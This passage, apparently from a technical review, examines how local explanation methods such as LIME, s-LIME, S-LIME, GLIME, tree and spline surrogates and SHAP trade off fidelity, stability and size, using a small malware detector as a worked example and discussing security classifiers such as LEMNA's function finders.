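Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with ten features and the function 10·x1 − 10·x2. At ν = 1 the surrogate's weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the function depends equally strongly on both features. At ν = 0.53 the second feature's weight dropped to zero, but the first feature's did not. They also proved that the surrogate generally misses the function's value at the explained input, even for a linear function. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) recovers their main result for LIME's default distance weights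 and for arbitrary bins.

On/off features avoid this failure. Their average is 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, so the bracket is always 1. But a relevant on/off feature can still get zero weight when the classifier is non-linear. If a detector gave 0.8 when exactly one of the two functions was present, each function's weight would be 0.8·(1 − 2p). This weight is zero with a very wide kernel and −0.77 at σ = 0.5.

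### Turning features down instead of off

In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine data. With a narrow kernel (σ = 0.1), LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero, because the kernel put almost all the sample weight on the original wine. Widening the kernel from the default σ of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

Their method, s-LIME (for "smoothed LIME"), changes how the copies are made. LIME switches an image patch off completely, whereas s-LIME blends it with a baseline such as black:

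new patch = z · original + (1 − z) · baseline

For each patch, z is a random number between 1 − σ and 1. All copies count equally, so a small σ brings them closer to the original without making most of them irrelevant. If the classifier is smooth, the weights approach its gradient as σ shrinks. The small detector's formula also accepts fractions, and s-LIME would give each function a weight of 0.8·(1 − σ/2). As σ falls from 1 to 0.2, this weight rises from 0.4 to 0.72 and R-squared rises from 0.86 to 0.998.

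For a small neural network trained on COMPAS, s-LIME had an average R-squared of 0.79, compared with 0.31 for LIME. These numbers are hard to compare because Gaudel and colleagues chose the best width for each method and the two methods use different neighbourhoods. Their test on classifiers with known relevant features is more convincing. For a logistic regression on the same data, s-LIME found all the relevant features and LIME found 52% of them.

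The advantage largely disappeared on decision trees and random forests. Their output changes in steps, so a small enough change to the input usually has no effect, and s-LIME then returns zeros too. The best width also varied between inputs. For three time series classified by the same deep network, R-squared peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so no single default would have suited all three.

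Gaudel and colleagues say that s-LIME cannot be defined for text, since it needs a classifier that accepts values between a feature's absence and presence. The same restriction rules out many malware detectors, because their features are binary, such as whether a program imports a given function.

### Why repeated runs name different features

Even at a fixed width, LIME draws new random copies each time it runs. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this step as the main source of LIME's instability. In *S-LIME* (2021), Zhou, Hooker and Wang ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer data set, with 1,000 copies per run. Each run listed five features, and only three features appeared in all 100 lists.

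The instability arises when two features have similarly strong correlations with what the surrogate has not yet explained. At each step, the lasso adds the feature with the strongest correlation. The program estimates these correlations from the copies, so random variation can change which of the two is added first.

Suppose the download function adds 0.01 to the small detector's score by itself. If every mask is equally likely, its true weight is 0.41 and the launch function's is 0.40. A one-feature explanation should include the download function, but with 1,000 random copies it would include the launch function instead in about 29% of runs.

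S-LIME (for "stabilized LIME", a different method from s-LIME) tests each such choice before accepting it. It requires

c1 − c2 > Zα · √(2V/n)

Here c1 and c2 are the estimated correlations of the two leading candidates, V is the variance of their difference for a single copy, and n is the number of copies. Zα is about 1.64 for a 5% error rate. If the gap is too small, the program uses the same formula to estimate how many copies it needs, generates them and starts again. In the example it would need about 17,000 copies. If the download function added 0.1 instead of 0.01, about 180 would be enough. In the original detector the two functions tie exactly, so no number of copies is sufficient, and the user has to set a maximum.

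Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table gives averages for 50 inputs, with 20 runs on each.

| Classifier | Features compared | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Random forest, breast cancer | top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
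| Recurrent network, sepsis | top 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis | top 5 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

An index of 0.34 means that two lists of five typically had only two or three features in common. The sepsis network takes 25 measurements at 24 time points, which gives LIME 600 features to choose from. But LIME always had 1,000 copies, while S-LIME could use up to 100,000 for this network. The results show that more copies make LIME far more stable, but not how much better S-LIME is than running LIME with 100,000 copies every time.

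Correlated features cause a harder problem. Suppose two features each add 0.2 to a score, and their correlation among the copies is 0.9. They are equally good candidates, so the lasso adds one of them first by chance. After refitting, the chosen feature gets a weight of 0.38, because it also accounts for most of the other's contribution. The surrogate's R-squared is 0.95 whichever feature is chosen, so the fit gives an analyst no reason to doubt the choice.

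Independent random masks avoid this problem, but neighbourhoods made of real files do not.

### What regularisation does to stability

A ridge penalty usually makes explanations more stable. With the two correlated features above, a mild ridge penalty gives each a weight of about 0.2 in every run, while the lasso may select only one. But the same penalty can make an explanation useless if the kernel is narrow.

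LIME's default ridge penalty has a strength of 1, whatever the distance weights add up to. With 1,000 copies of the flagged file spread evenly over the eight masks, the penalty hardly matters at σ = 1, where each function still gets a weight of 0.58. At σ = 0.5, the penalty lowers each function's weight from 0.79 to 0.55. At σ = 0.25, the weight falls from 0.80 to 0.00001, because the altered copies count for so little that almost any non-zero weight would increase the penalty more than it reduced the weighted error.

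Tan and colleagues blame this imbalance for much of LIME's instability on images, where the default width is 0.25. For an image with 20 patches, a copy with half of them nullified has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy with one nullified patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, but only about one copy in 50,000 has fewer than two nullified patches. With sample weights this small, the surrogate's coefficients shrink towards zero, and small random differences determine their ranking.

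This seems to contradict Mardaoui and Garreau's finding that the penalty hardly matters for text, but they also show that LIME's text version bases the distance weight on the share of words removed, so the weights do not shrink towards zero as a document gets longer. A width of 0.25 can therefore give an almost empty neighbourhood with one distance measure and a broad one with another.

GLIME draws copies near the input instead of weighting them by distance. One version, GLIME-Binomial, uses the probability p given earlier, and another, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input. Tan and colleagues tested both on 100 photographs, comparing the top 20 patches from ten runs. At the default width, LIME had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, while both GLIME versions were stable with 200 to 400.

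Agreement between runs of GLIME-Binomial is not enough to show that its explanations are informative. By the formula for p, a patch is off only once in about nine million draws at σ = 0.25. A sample of 400 copies of an image with 40 patches would almost certainly contain only the original image, and repeated runs would agree because they all fitted that same image. However, Tan and colleagues also report a higher R-squared than LIME's, which suggests that their experiments used a distance measure whose weights fall more slowly.

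Tan and colleagues' proofs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they give a number of copies that is sufficient for a stable result but not necessary. That number grows with 2^(8d) for LIME, where d is the number of features, but only with d⁵ for GLIME-Binomial. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that a number growing only with d⁷ is enough for LIME without the ridge penalty, so LIME may need far fewer copies than the 2^(8d) bound implies.

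With a narrow kernel, dropping the penalty made LIME only slightly more stable in the experiments, because too few informative copies remained to determine the surrogate's weights. Dropping the distance weights helped more. At kernel widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

A recent comparison shows that stability is a poor guide to fidelity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) used LIME and ten of its variants to explain a neural network with four hidden layers on eight data sets. The table averages the results for LIME and four variants with linear surrogates. DLIME fits its surrogate to a cluster of real training examples, OptiLIME searches for a good kernel width, and BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, another form of regularisation.

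| Method | Average fidelity (R²) | Average stability (cosine similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| GLIME | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| DLIME | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| OptiLIME | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| BayLIME | 0.60 | 0.94 |

DLIME is perfectly stable because it draws no random copies, but it had the lowest fidelity of the five methods. GLIME had higher fidelity than LIME on all eight data sets, which supports Tan and colleagues' results on a different kind of data.

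LIME looks much more stable here than in Zhou and colleagues' tests, partly because the measure here is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two whole lists of weights. The lists (0.41, 0.40, 0) and (0.40, 0.41, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, even though a one-feature explanation would name a different function for each. The Jaccard index is a better measure for an analyst who reads only the top few features.

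Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also include "sLIME", for which they cite S-LIME. But they describe it as adjusting the kernel width, whereas S-LIME adjusts the number of copies, so their results are not good evidence about S-LIME. They still regard the consistency and trustworthiness of LIME's explanations as a central challenge, citing the survey by Knab and colleagues.

### Inputs that no real program produces

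More copies and a better width do not help if the copies are impossible. Many of the functions in LEMNA's tests begin with the bytes 55 89 e5. If an explainer sets the first byte to zero, a processor would read 00 89 and the next four bytes as one instruction that adds a number to a value in memory. A compiler is very unlikely to start a function with that instruction. Feature lists have the same problem. If one feature records that a PDF file names the software that produced it, and another records that this name contains capital letters, no real file can have the second feature without the first.

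The classifier still returns a score for such inputs, but nothing in its training tested whether that score made sense. The surrogate then describes behaviour that never occurs when the classifier is in use. Suppose no real program has the launch function without the download function. The detectors 0.8·z1·z2 and 0.8·z2 then produce identical scores on every real program, but LIME explains them differently.

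| Neighbourhood | Surrogate for 0.8·z1·z2 | Surrogate for 0.8·z2 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight masks | −0.2 + 0.4·z1 + 0.4·z2 | 0.8·z2 |
| Possible programs only | 0.8·z2 | 0.8·z2 |

The first row differs only because of the two impossible masks. Without them, both surrogates are identical and fit perfectly. Classifiers built to mislead LIME and SHAP also exploit this sensitivity to impossible inputs.

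Researchers have tried to make the copies more realistic, but none of the methods above solves the problem for programs. GLIME-Gauss keeps its copies close to the input, which suits photographs, but adding a little noise to a byte or an imported function does not produce a valid feature. Values borrowed from real files may be impossible in combination, even if each is plausible alone. DLIME uses only real examples, but it needs access to the training data, and a rare file may have few close neighbours. Real examples also bring back correlated features, and the lasso chooses between these almost arbitrarily, so a more realistic neighbourhood can make the choice of features less stable.

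### No explainer is best on every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that no explainer can be best on every neighbourhood. They showed that eight common explainers, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, fit a simple model to the classifier and differ only in their neighbourhood and their measure of error. If no simple model matches the classifier everywhere, a surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another.

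The small detector shows why. Take any weighted sum g and write its gap as f − g. The weights and the intercept cancel out in the following combination of gaps, so it has the same value for every g:

gap(1,1) − gap(1,0) − gap(0,1) + gap(0,0) = 0.8

If four gaps produce 0.8, at least one of them must be 0.2 or larger in size. g will therefore score poorly in a neighbourhood that consists mostly of that combination of functions, however well it does elsewhere.

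The ranking of two surrogates can reverse in the same way. The table compares the best surrogate for p = 0.5 with the best one for p = 0.9, each scored on both neighbourhoods.

| Surrogate | Fidelity error at p = 0.5 | Fidelity error at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 + 0.4·z1 + 0.4·z2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| −0.65 + 0.72·z1 + 0.72·z2 | 0.108 | 0.005 |

The surrogate fitted to each neighbourhood has the lowest error there. At p = 0.5, the second surrogate is barely better than a constant prediction, which has an error of 0.12. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added different kinds of random noise to photographs. Each kind gave the highest fidelity at a different distance from the original, usually one larger than the σ used to generate the noise.

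Published fidelity scores are comparable only if they come from the same neighbourhood. Tan and colleagues took LIME's R-squared from LIME's program, which calculates it on the perturbed copies that LIME samples, so part of GLIME's advantage may come from a neighbourhood that is easier to fit. A fairer test would fix the neighbourhood first, draw new copies from it and score every surrogate on those.

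The choice of neighbourhood should depend on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who wants to know which single change would stop the alarm on the flagged file needs copies with only one or two changes, so the second surrogate is better. The first is better for learning how the detector treats programs with many different combinations of these features.

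## Do non-linear surrogates ease the trade-off?

With all eight masks equally likely, no weighted sum can bring the small detector's fidelity error below 0.04. A decision tree can bring it to zero with the same two features. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through them ends at a leaf that holds a prediction:

- If the download function is absent, the score is 0.
- If the download function is present but the launch function is absent, the score is 0.
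- If both are present, the score is 0.8.

This tree has three leaves and a depth of two, meaning at most two splits on any path. It matches the detector on every mask, so its error is zero under any neighbourhood weighting. It also shows that the detector reacts only when both functions are present, which LIME's two weights of 0.4 do not reveal.

With a budget of one feature, the tree has no advantage over the weighted sum. The best version of each gives 0.4 when the download function is present and 0 otherwise, with an error of 0.08. They match because an on/off feature takes only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points.

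Trees do worse when feature effects are additive. Suppose another detector has five features, each of which raises the score by 0.2. A weighted sum with five weights reproduces the score exactly, but a tree must test all five features on every path to do the same, which takes 32 leaves. The table compares the two surrogates at equal numbers of fitted values, counting leaf predictions for the tree and weights plus the intercept for the sum, with all masks equally likely.

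| Detector | Fitted values | R² of weighted sum | R² of tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 if both functions are present | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 for each of five features | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Programs can also miss the right tree, because most build it greedily, choosing at each step the question that reduces the error most. If a detector gave 0.8 when exactly one of the two functions was present, a tree with four leaves would be exact, but no first question would reduce the error. A greedy program might then stop without asking any question, or ask about the company name first.

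### Trees for several classes

LIMEtree, the method of Sokol and Flach, replaces LIME's weighted sum with a tree whose leaves predict the probabilities of several classes at once. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, so its explanations for two classes may use different features and conflict. In LIMEtree all the classes share the same questions. The loss is

L = Σ π(z) · ½ Σc (fc(z) − gc(z))² / Σ π(z)

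where c runs over the explained classes. The factor ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1, and it disappears if there is only one class. The program adds questions until the loss falls to a limit set by the user. The user therefore fixes the fidelity and accepts whatever size of tree it requires, whereas LIME's user fixes the length.

With d on/off features, a tree with 2^d leaves can give every mask its own leaf and match any classifier perfectly. Such a tree has eight leaves for the small detector but more than a million for an image with 20 patches, so the guarantee is of little use for readable explanations.

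Sokol and Flach compared the method with LIME on image and tabular data, and ran a pilot study of users' preferences. A tree that grows until it reaches a set fidelity may be much larger than LIME's list, so higher fidelity alone would not show that trees ease the trade-off.

### Splines

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, bend the surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that Jerome Friedman published in 1991. It builds a model from hinge functions:

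max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x)

The surrogate is a weighted sum of hinges, each flat on one side of a knot t and a sloping line on the other. The method can also multiply hinges of different features. If a detector's score started to rise only above a file size of 1 MB, one hinge could represent this, while a weighted sum of the raw features would spread the rise over all sizes.

For on/off features, only products of hinges improve on a linear surrogate. A hinge on z1 takes at most two values, so a linear term can match it exactly, but the product of a hinge on z1 and one on z2 can give 0.8·z1·z2, which is the small detector's formula.

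Shrestha and colleagues compare their method, HF-LIME, with LIME and LEMON. LEMON fits a linear surrogate but, like HF-LIME, draws its copies from a ball around the input, so the difference between these two comes from HF-LIME's splines. They test the methods on five data sets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease) with 9 to 32 features, and measure the root mean square error on 50,000 copies. The table averages the published errors over the data sets and six kernel widths.

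| Target classifier | LIME | LEMON (linear) | HF-LIME (splines) | Reduction from LEMON to HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.259 | 0.134 | 0.095 | 29% |
| Random forest | 0.214 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 44% |
| Neural network | 0.361 | 0.181 | 0.150 | 17% |

Shrestha and colleagues report an average reduction of 65% compared with LIME and 32% compared with LEMON. Much of the improvement over LIME therefore did not require a non-linear surrogate. The splines also helped least on the neural network, the kind of classifier that LEMNA was designed to explain. The average reduction there was only 5% at LIME's default kernel width.

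Fourteen of LIME's 90 errors in this comparison are above 0.5, which is suspiciously high because a constant prediction of 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5 when the classifier returns probabilities. LEMON is also linear, and its error never exceeds 0.35. LIME's worst results must therefore come from how the program sampled and fitted the surrogate, not from the limits of a linear model.

Here too, the surrogates may have differed in complexity. Shrestha and colleagues do not report how many hinges the non-linear surrogates used, so the 32% gain came from a more flexible model of unknown length.

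### Neural decision trees

An ordinary tree changes its prediction abruptly at each threshold. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos smooth these jumps. Their method, NDT-LIME, first fits an ordinary tree to the altered copies and then converts it into a small neural network with the same questions. Where the tree would output +1 or −1 depending on the side of a threshold α, the network outputs

tanh(γ·(x − α))

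which rises gradually from −1 to +1. Training then adjusts the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce LIME's distance-weighted squared gap.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set γ to 1 in their experiments. With this setting, before the final training, a value half a unit above the threshold gives 0.46, where a hard question would give 1, so an input partly follows several paths at once. They argue that an analyst can still trace a single path from root to leaf, but that path only approximately explains the surrogate's prediction.

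The table gives the R-squared scores used to calculate the earlier averages for LIME and GLIME, which are linear, and adds scores for the two kinds of tree. The target classifier is again a neural network.

| Data set | LIME | GLIME | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
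| Digits | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The neural tree had the highest average, but the best model depended on the data set. On California Housing, even an ordinary tree roughly tripled LIME's R-squared. On Ames Housing, LIME beat both trees, presumably because the network was close to linear around those inputs and a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. GLIME, which changes only the sampling, beat the ordinary tree on average and the neural tree on two data sets. However, it uses a different neighbourhood, so that comparison is less exact.

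Bouyahia and Kalogeratos do not report the size of the trees, so this comparison does not control for complexity. Their definition of fidelity also allows a surrogate to be scored on the same copies used to fit it, which would help a flexible surrogate more than a linear one.

Their informal error rates indicate how quickly ordinary trees grow. For a smooth classifier, the bound on a tree's error falls in proportion to 2^(−D/m), where D is the depth and m is the effective number of dimensions near the input. If m is 5, halving the bound takes five more levels and up to 32 times as many leaves. With soft questions the rate is 2^(−2D/m), so the same improvement takes about six times as many leaves. (The paper's closing ranking puts ordinary trees ahead of neural ones, which contradicts these rates.)

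The neural tree was less stable than LIME on some data sets. On Digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may increase the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. But an analyst would have to run the program several times to benefit, and would still have to decide which explanation to believe.

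Another problem is that a non-linear surrogate can lose its fidelity if the analyst receives only a list of weights. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the explanation as the surrogate's gradient so that they can prove explanations change smoothly between inputs. The formula 0.8·z1·z2 fits the small detector perfectly, and its gradient at the flagged file is (0.8, 0.8, 0). If the analyst reads that list as an anchored weighted sum, the sum is −0.8 + 0.8·z1 + 0.8·z2, which gives −0.8 when both functions are missing, while the formula gives 0. The sum's error over the eight masks is 0.16, which is worse than the 0.12 of a constant.

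### A few models for many inputs

An analyst who handles hundreds of alarms may have to read hundreds of local explanations, many of them nearly alike. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) keeps the individual models simple and reduces their number instead. The program collects explanations from an existing explainer such as LIME, applies each one to every input in the data set, and records the errors. An explanation covers an input if its error there is at most a tolerance ε. The coverage of a set of explanations is the share of inputs that at least one of them covers.

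The program then builds a set of k explanations greedily. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. Suppose explanation A covers inputs 1 to 4, B covers 5 to 8, and C covers 2 to 6. With k = 2, the program takes C first and then B, and covers seven of the eight inputs, although A and B together would cover all of them. A theorem from 1978 guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least

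1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of the best possible coverage. This is 75% for two explanations, 67% for five, and never less than 63%. A second version of the program minimises the average error, with each input using the best explanation in the set. A third gives equal weight to coverage and to the reduction in error.

For the small detector, two linear models are enough. The constant 0 covers every file that lacks at least one function, and −0.8 + 0.8·z1 + 0.8·z2 covers the flagged file. As with a mixture of regressions, the user has to know which model applies. The program assigns each training input to the model with the lowest error on it, which requires the classifier's output. A new input gets the same model as its nearest neighbour in the training data.

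Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on six regression data sets, using squared error, and six classification data sets, using a distance between class probabilities. On selected data sets, as few as five explanations matched or beat the fidelity of the full set of 500 on new inputs. The versions that take error into account did best, and all three beat random selection. Five can beat 500 because a new input has no explanation of its own, and a model chosen because it fits many inputs probably transfers better than one fitted around a single neighbour.

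A simpler baseline sometimes did better still. On Adult, an income data set, a single global linear model had a lower error on new inputs than the full set of local explanations, although it covered only about 60% of the data. These errors are also averaged over real inputs rather than over the neighbourhood of one file, so five models may describe a detector well in general and still be inaccurate for the alarm that an analyst has to explain.

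### Comparing the length of different models

A set of five models can still be a long explanation, because the limit k applies to the number of models rather than the number of weights. For a data set with 57 features, five models could contain up to 285 weights, and the analyst would also need the rule that assigns an input to a model. A separate explanation with five weights is shorter if there is only one alarm to explain. But a hundred such explanations contain 500 weights, so a reusable set becomes more attractive as the number of alarms grows.

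Trees are just as hard to compare with lists of weights. Sokol and Flach measure a linear surrogate's complexity by dividing its number of non-zero weights by d, the number of available features. For a tree, they divide either the depth by d or the number of leaves by 2^d. For an image with 20 patches, a linear surrogate with five non-zero weights has a complexity of 0.25. A full tree of depth five also has a complexity of 0.25 by depth, but only 0.00003 by number of leaves, even though its 31 questions are enough to cover all 20 patches.

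How much of the tree an analyst must read also depends on their question. One path of at most five conditions explains why the tree gave its prediction, but finding out which changes would alter that prediction may require reading many other paths. A weighted sum avoids this because each feature has the same effect everywhere.

Besides using one neighbourhood and fresh copies, a fair comparison would give every method the same features and number of queries, and score the explanation in the form the analyst receives. It would also plot error against size for each kind of model, because a single pair of scores can hide a large difference in size. Size is still only a stand-in for reading effort. A more direct test would be to show people the explanations, ask them what the classifier would do if particular features changed, and record their accuracy and time. Sokol and Flach's pilot study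 looked at preferences instead.

### Untested on security classifiers

None of these papers tests its method on a malware, binary-code or intrusion classifier. The closest case is a spam filter, from one of the 12 data sets in the ExplainReduce paper. Shrestha and colleagues discuss LEMNA as an earlier attempt at non-linear explanation but do not include it in their experiments.

Trees seem well suited to some of these classifiers. If a function finder reacted to the bytes 31 ed 5e only as a sequence, a tree could express this with three questions. Longer combinations would be much harder to find. If each byte has an even chance of staying in a copy, only about one copy in 1,024 keeps ten particular bytes, so a sample of 500, the number LEMNA uses, will probably contain no such copy. A large tree also bases each prediction on few copies, about 16 on average when 500 copies are divided among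 32 leaves.

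## What can an analyst conclude from a faithful explanation?

The tree with three leaves matches the small detector on every mask, so it explains the detector's decision about the flagged file as faithfully as possible. The file may still be harmless, because many legitimate programs download updates and launch them, and the detector would also flag those.

An analyst may read a list of features as support for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

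| Claim | Evidence for it | In the small detector |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate matches the classifier | A low fidelity error on new copies of the input | The tree's error is zero |
| The listed features drive the decision | New runs of the classifier with those features changed | Removing either function lowers the score from 0.8 to 0 |
| The classifier's reason is a good one | Knowledge of malware and of how the training data came about | The share of harmless programs that also download and launch |

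Fidelity directly supports only the claim that the surrogate's output matches the classifier's. The surrogate can still omit a feature that the classifier uses. When the neighbourhood left out impossible programs, 0.8·z2 fitted the detector perfectly without the download function, which the detector uses. Fidelity also cannot show that the classifier's reason is good, because the formula compares only the two outputs and doesn't use the file's true label.

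### Known rules and misleading bytes

Guo and colleagues looked through LEMNA's explanations for reasons a reverse engineer would recognise. In one example, the O0 network correctly detected a function start at the byte 55, and LEMNA's explanation matched the usual opening 55 89 e5. These instructions save the caller's frame pointer, which keeps track of its place on the stack, and set up a new one. The standard for compiled programs requires a function to save the old pointer if it maintains a new one. The network's reason is therefore good, but we know this from the standard rather than from LEMNA's fit.

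A classifier can follow a sensible rule and still make a wrong prediction. At O1, 74% of functions end with a return instruction, the byte c3, so the byte after it is likely to start a new function. One of the network's correct detections fits this rule. In another program, the compiler had placed a return in the middle of a function, and the network wrongly detected a function start. LEMNA marked c3 as the main reason for that error, an explanation an analyst would find sensible.

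The O0 network missed the beginning of the start-up routine _start (31 ed 5e), and LEMNA attributed the error to the bytes 50 fd just before it. These bytes belong to a jump instruction that, according to Guo and colleagues, almost always occurs in the middle of functions. Here it was the last instruction of a special region of the program, immediately before _start.

Another published example gives this explanation some support. In that program the O0 network did detect _start, and the printed bytes are almost the same:

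- missed: e9 **50 fd** ff ff 31 ed 5e
- detected: e9 **00 f9** ff ff 31 ed 5e

The two sequences differ only in the bytes that LEMNA marked, but the network also reads the surrounding bytes, which may differ as well. Putting 00 f9 into the missed sequence and rerunning the network would have been a direct test, but the paper does not report doing this.

If LEMNA's explanation was right, the network relied on poor evidence. The two bytes encode the length of the jump, here 688 bytes backwards. In that region, the length depends on how many library functions the program calls, which has no bearing on whether a function starts next. An analyst would need to know the file format to see this.

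Guo and colleagues chose these examples by grouping identical explanations and picking the "most representative" ones. They print 15 examples for the function finders but do not report how many detections each one represents. The examples show that the networks learned some known rules, but not how often the networks rely on those rules.

### Did retraining remove the causes of errors?

Guo and colleagues then tried to correct the classifiers. For each error, they made several copies of the input, replaced the five features to which LEMNA attributed the error with random values, and added the copies to the training data. They intended the copies to weaken the misleading pattern and leave the right one in place. They then retrained each network for 40 passes through the data.

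| Classifier | Copies per false negative | Copies per false positive | False negatives, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 5 | 5 | 3 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Function starts, O1 | 3 | 4 | 48 → 23 | 33 → 29 |
| Function starts, O2 | 4 | 5 | 107 → 59 | 129 → 62 |
| Function starts, O3 | 2 | 5 | 83 → 15 | 41 → 39 |
| PDF malware | 6 | 15 | 28 → 10 | 13 → 5 |

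Total errors across the five classifiers fell by half, from 486 to 242. False alarms and missed detections both fell for every classifier, so the improvement did not come just from raising alarms more or less often.

However, the retrained function finders were probably scored on the same errors used to retrain them. The table counts errors on the test set, and the paper describes making copies for each false positive and false negative without mentioning a separate set of errors. It also calls such inputs outliers in the training data, which leaves some doubt. If the copies came from the test set, the function finders had already been trained on nearly identical versions of the inputs used to score them. Each copy kept 195 of 200 bytes and came with the correct answer, so a network could learn that answer from the 195 bytes, whichever five were random.

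Randomising five arbitrary features instead of LEMNA's five would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control. Retraining alone could also have changed the results, and the paper reports no retraining without the new copies. The PDF classifier, for instance, was originally trained for 30 passes and retrained for 40. The O0 network made only four errors before retraining, so they could easily have disappeared by chance.

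The choice of settings may have helped too. On O2, adding more copies per false positive reduced false positives but could increase false negatives, and adding more copies per false negative had the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues published a setting that kept the two kinds of error fairly balanced. They found the results stable with 2 to 10 copies per error, but used 15 per false positive for PDF files.

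The retrained networks made fewer errors on the test set, but this does not show that LEMNA had found the causes of the errors. To test this, Guo and colleagues could have made copies from half of the errors, scored the network on the other half, and compared LEMNA's features with random ones.

### Credit for features that the classifier ignores

Some explanations give credit to features that the classifier does not use at all. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* proves this for conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features from files that share the known ones. This avoids impossible files, but it lets one feature take credit for another that tends to occur with it. With one feature that the classifier uses and one that it ignores, the ignored feature gets

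½ · (average score of files that share its value − average score of all files)

Suppose 20% of the programs in a collection have both the download and the launch function, so the small detector's average score is 0.16. Among programs with a company name, 30% have both functions, and the average score is 0.24. If the two functions count as a single feature, the company name gets a credit of 0.04, even though the detector doesn't use it. In another collection with the same overall average, only 10% of the programs with a company name have both functions, and the credit is −0.04.

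The paper also proves that if m features carry exactly the same information, each gets 1/m of the credit, even if the classifier uses only one. When the researchers duplicated features in an experiment on Windows malware, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit, close to the predicted half. They describe the detector as fixed, but they explain their results partly by which duplicates its decision trees used. A model cannot use columns that did not exist when it was trained, so they must have retrained it. Some of the duplicates' credit may therefore reflect the detector's real use of them, which makes the experiment weaker evidence than the proof.

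A local surrogate fitted to real files can make the same mistake if it leaves out the feature the classifier uses. An analyst can check this by changing only the suspicious feature and running the classifier again.

### Artefacts in the training data

A classifier's decisions can depend on a feature that has nothing to do with security. Such a feature may be an artefact of how researchers collected their data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke and colleagues studied their classifiers mainly with white-box methods and report artefacts in the explanations of several of them.

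For PDF files, the explanations listed the number of JavaScript elements, a sensible sign of malware, but also the number of US-letter-sized boxes. In Drebin+, the Android malware detector, common features such as a touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet permission counted as evidence that an app was harmless. VulDeePecker, which detects vulnerable source code, gave weight to brackets and semicolons.

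Other explanations pointed to real malicious behaviour. Explanations for Drebin+ gave high relevance to the permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges at premium numbers. In DAMD's explanations for the GoldDream malware family, the relevant instructions were in code that intercepts messages and calls.

Even a sensible feature can be a weak basis for a detector. About 88% of the malicious PDF files contained JavaScript, compared with 6% of the harmless ones, so Warnecke and colleagues warn that an attacker could evade the detector by avoiding or hiding JavaScript. LEMNA includes an example of such a failure, in which the classifier missed a malicious PDF file whose two listed JavaScript features were both 0.

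The PDF results also show that a feature can affect the score without helping to separate the classes. For malicious files, integrated gradients gave a high rank to a feature for the average position of pages, although that feature was on in every file of both classes. It presumably ranked high because the method compares each file with a neutral input in which the feature is off. An analyst could easily mistake such a feature for a sign of malware.

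*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) follows up the suspicion about VulDeePecker by explaining the network's output for every snippet in the training set and collecting the ten most relevant tokens of each. An opening bracket appeared in 61% of these lists. That is weak evidence by itself, because brackets are common in code. If a snippet of 50 tokens contains four opening brackets, a random choice of ten tokens includes at least one of them 60% of the time.

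A comparison with a simpler model is more convincing. A linear classifier that used only runs of three tokens, and had about one eighteenth as many parameters as VulDeePecker, found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with VulDeePecker's 81.8% at the same rate of false alarms. VulDeePecker probably gained little from processing the code in order, and may just have combined tokens associated with vulnerable code.

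Changing the data is another way to check for an artefact. In the same paper, a linear malware detector was trained on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com was among the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app, which suggests that it had partly learned where the apps came from. When the malware came from Google Play instead, the detector caught 84.6% of it, down from 96.4%. Malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to detect, which could explain some of the drop.

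### Faithful to the model, less accurate on the data

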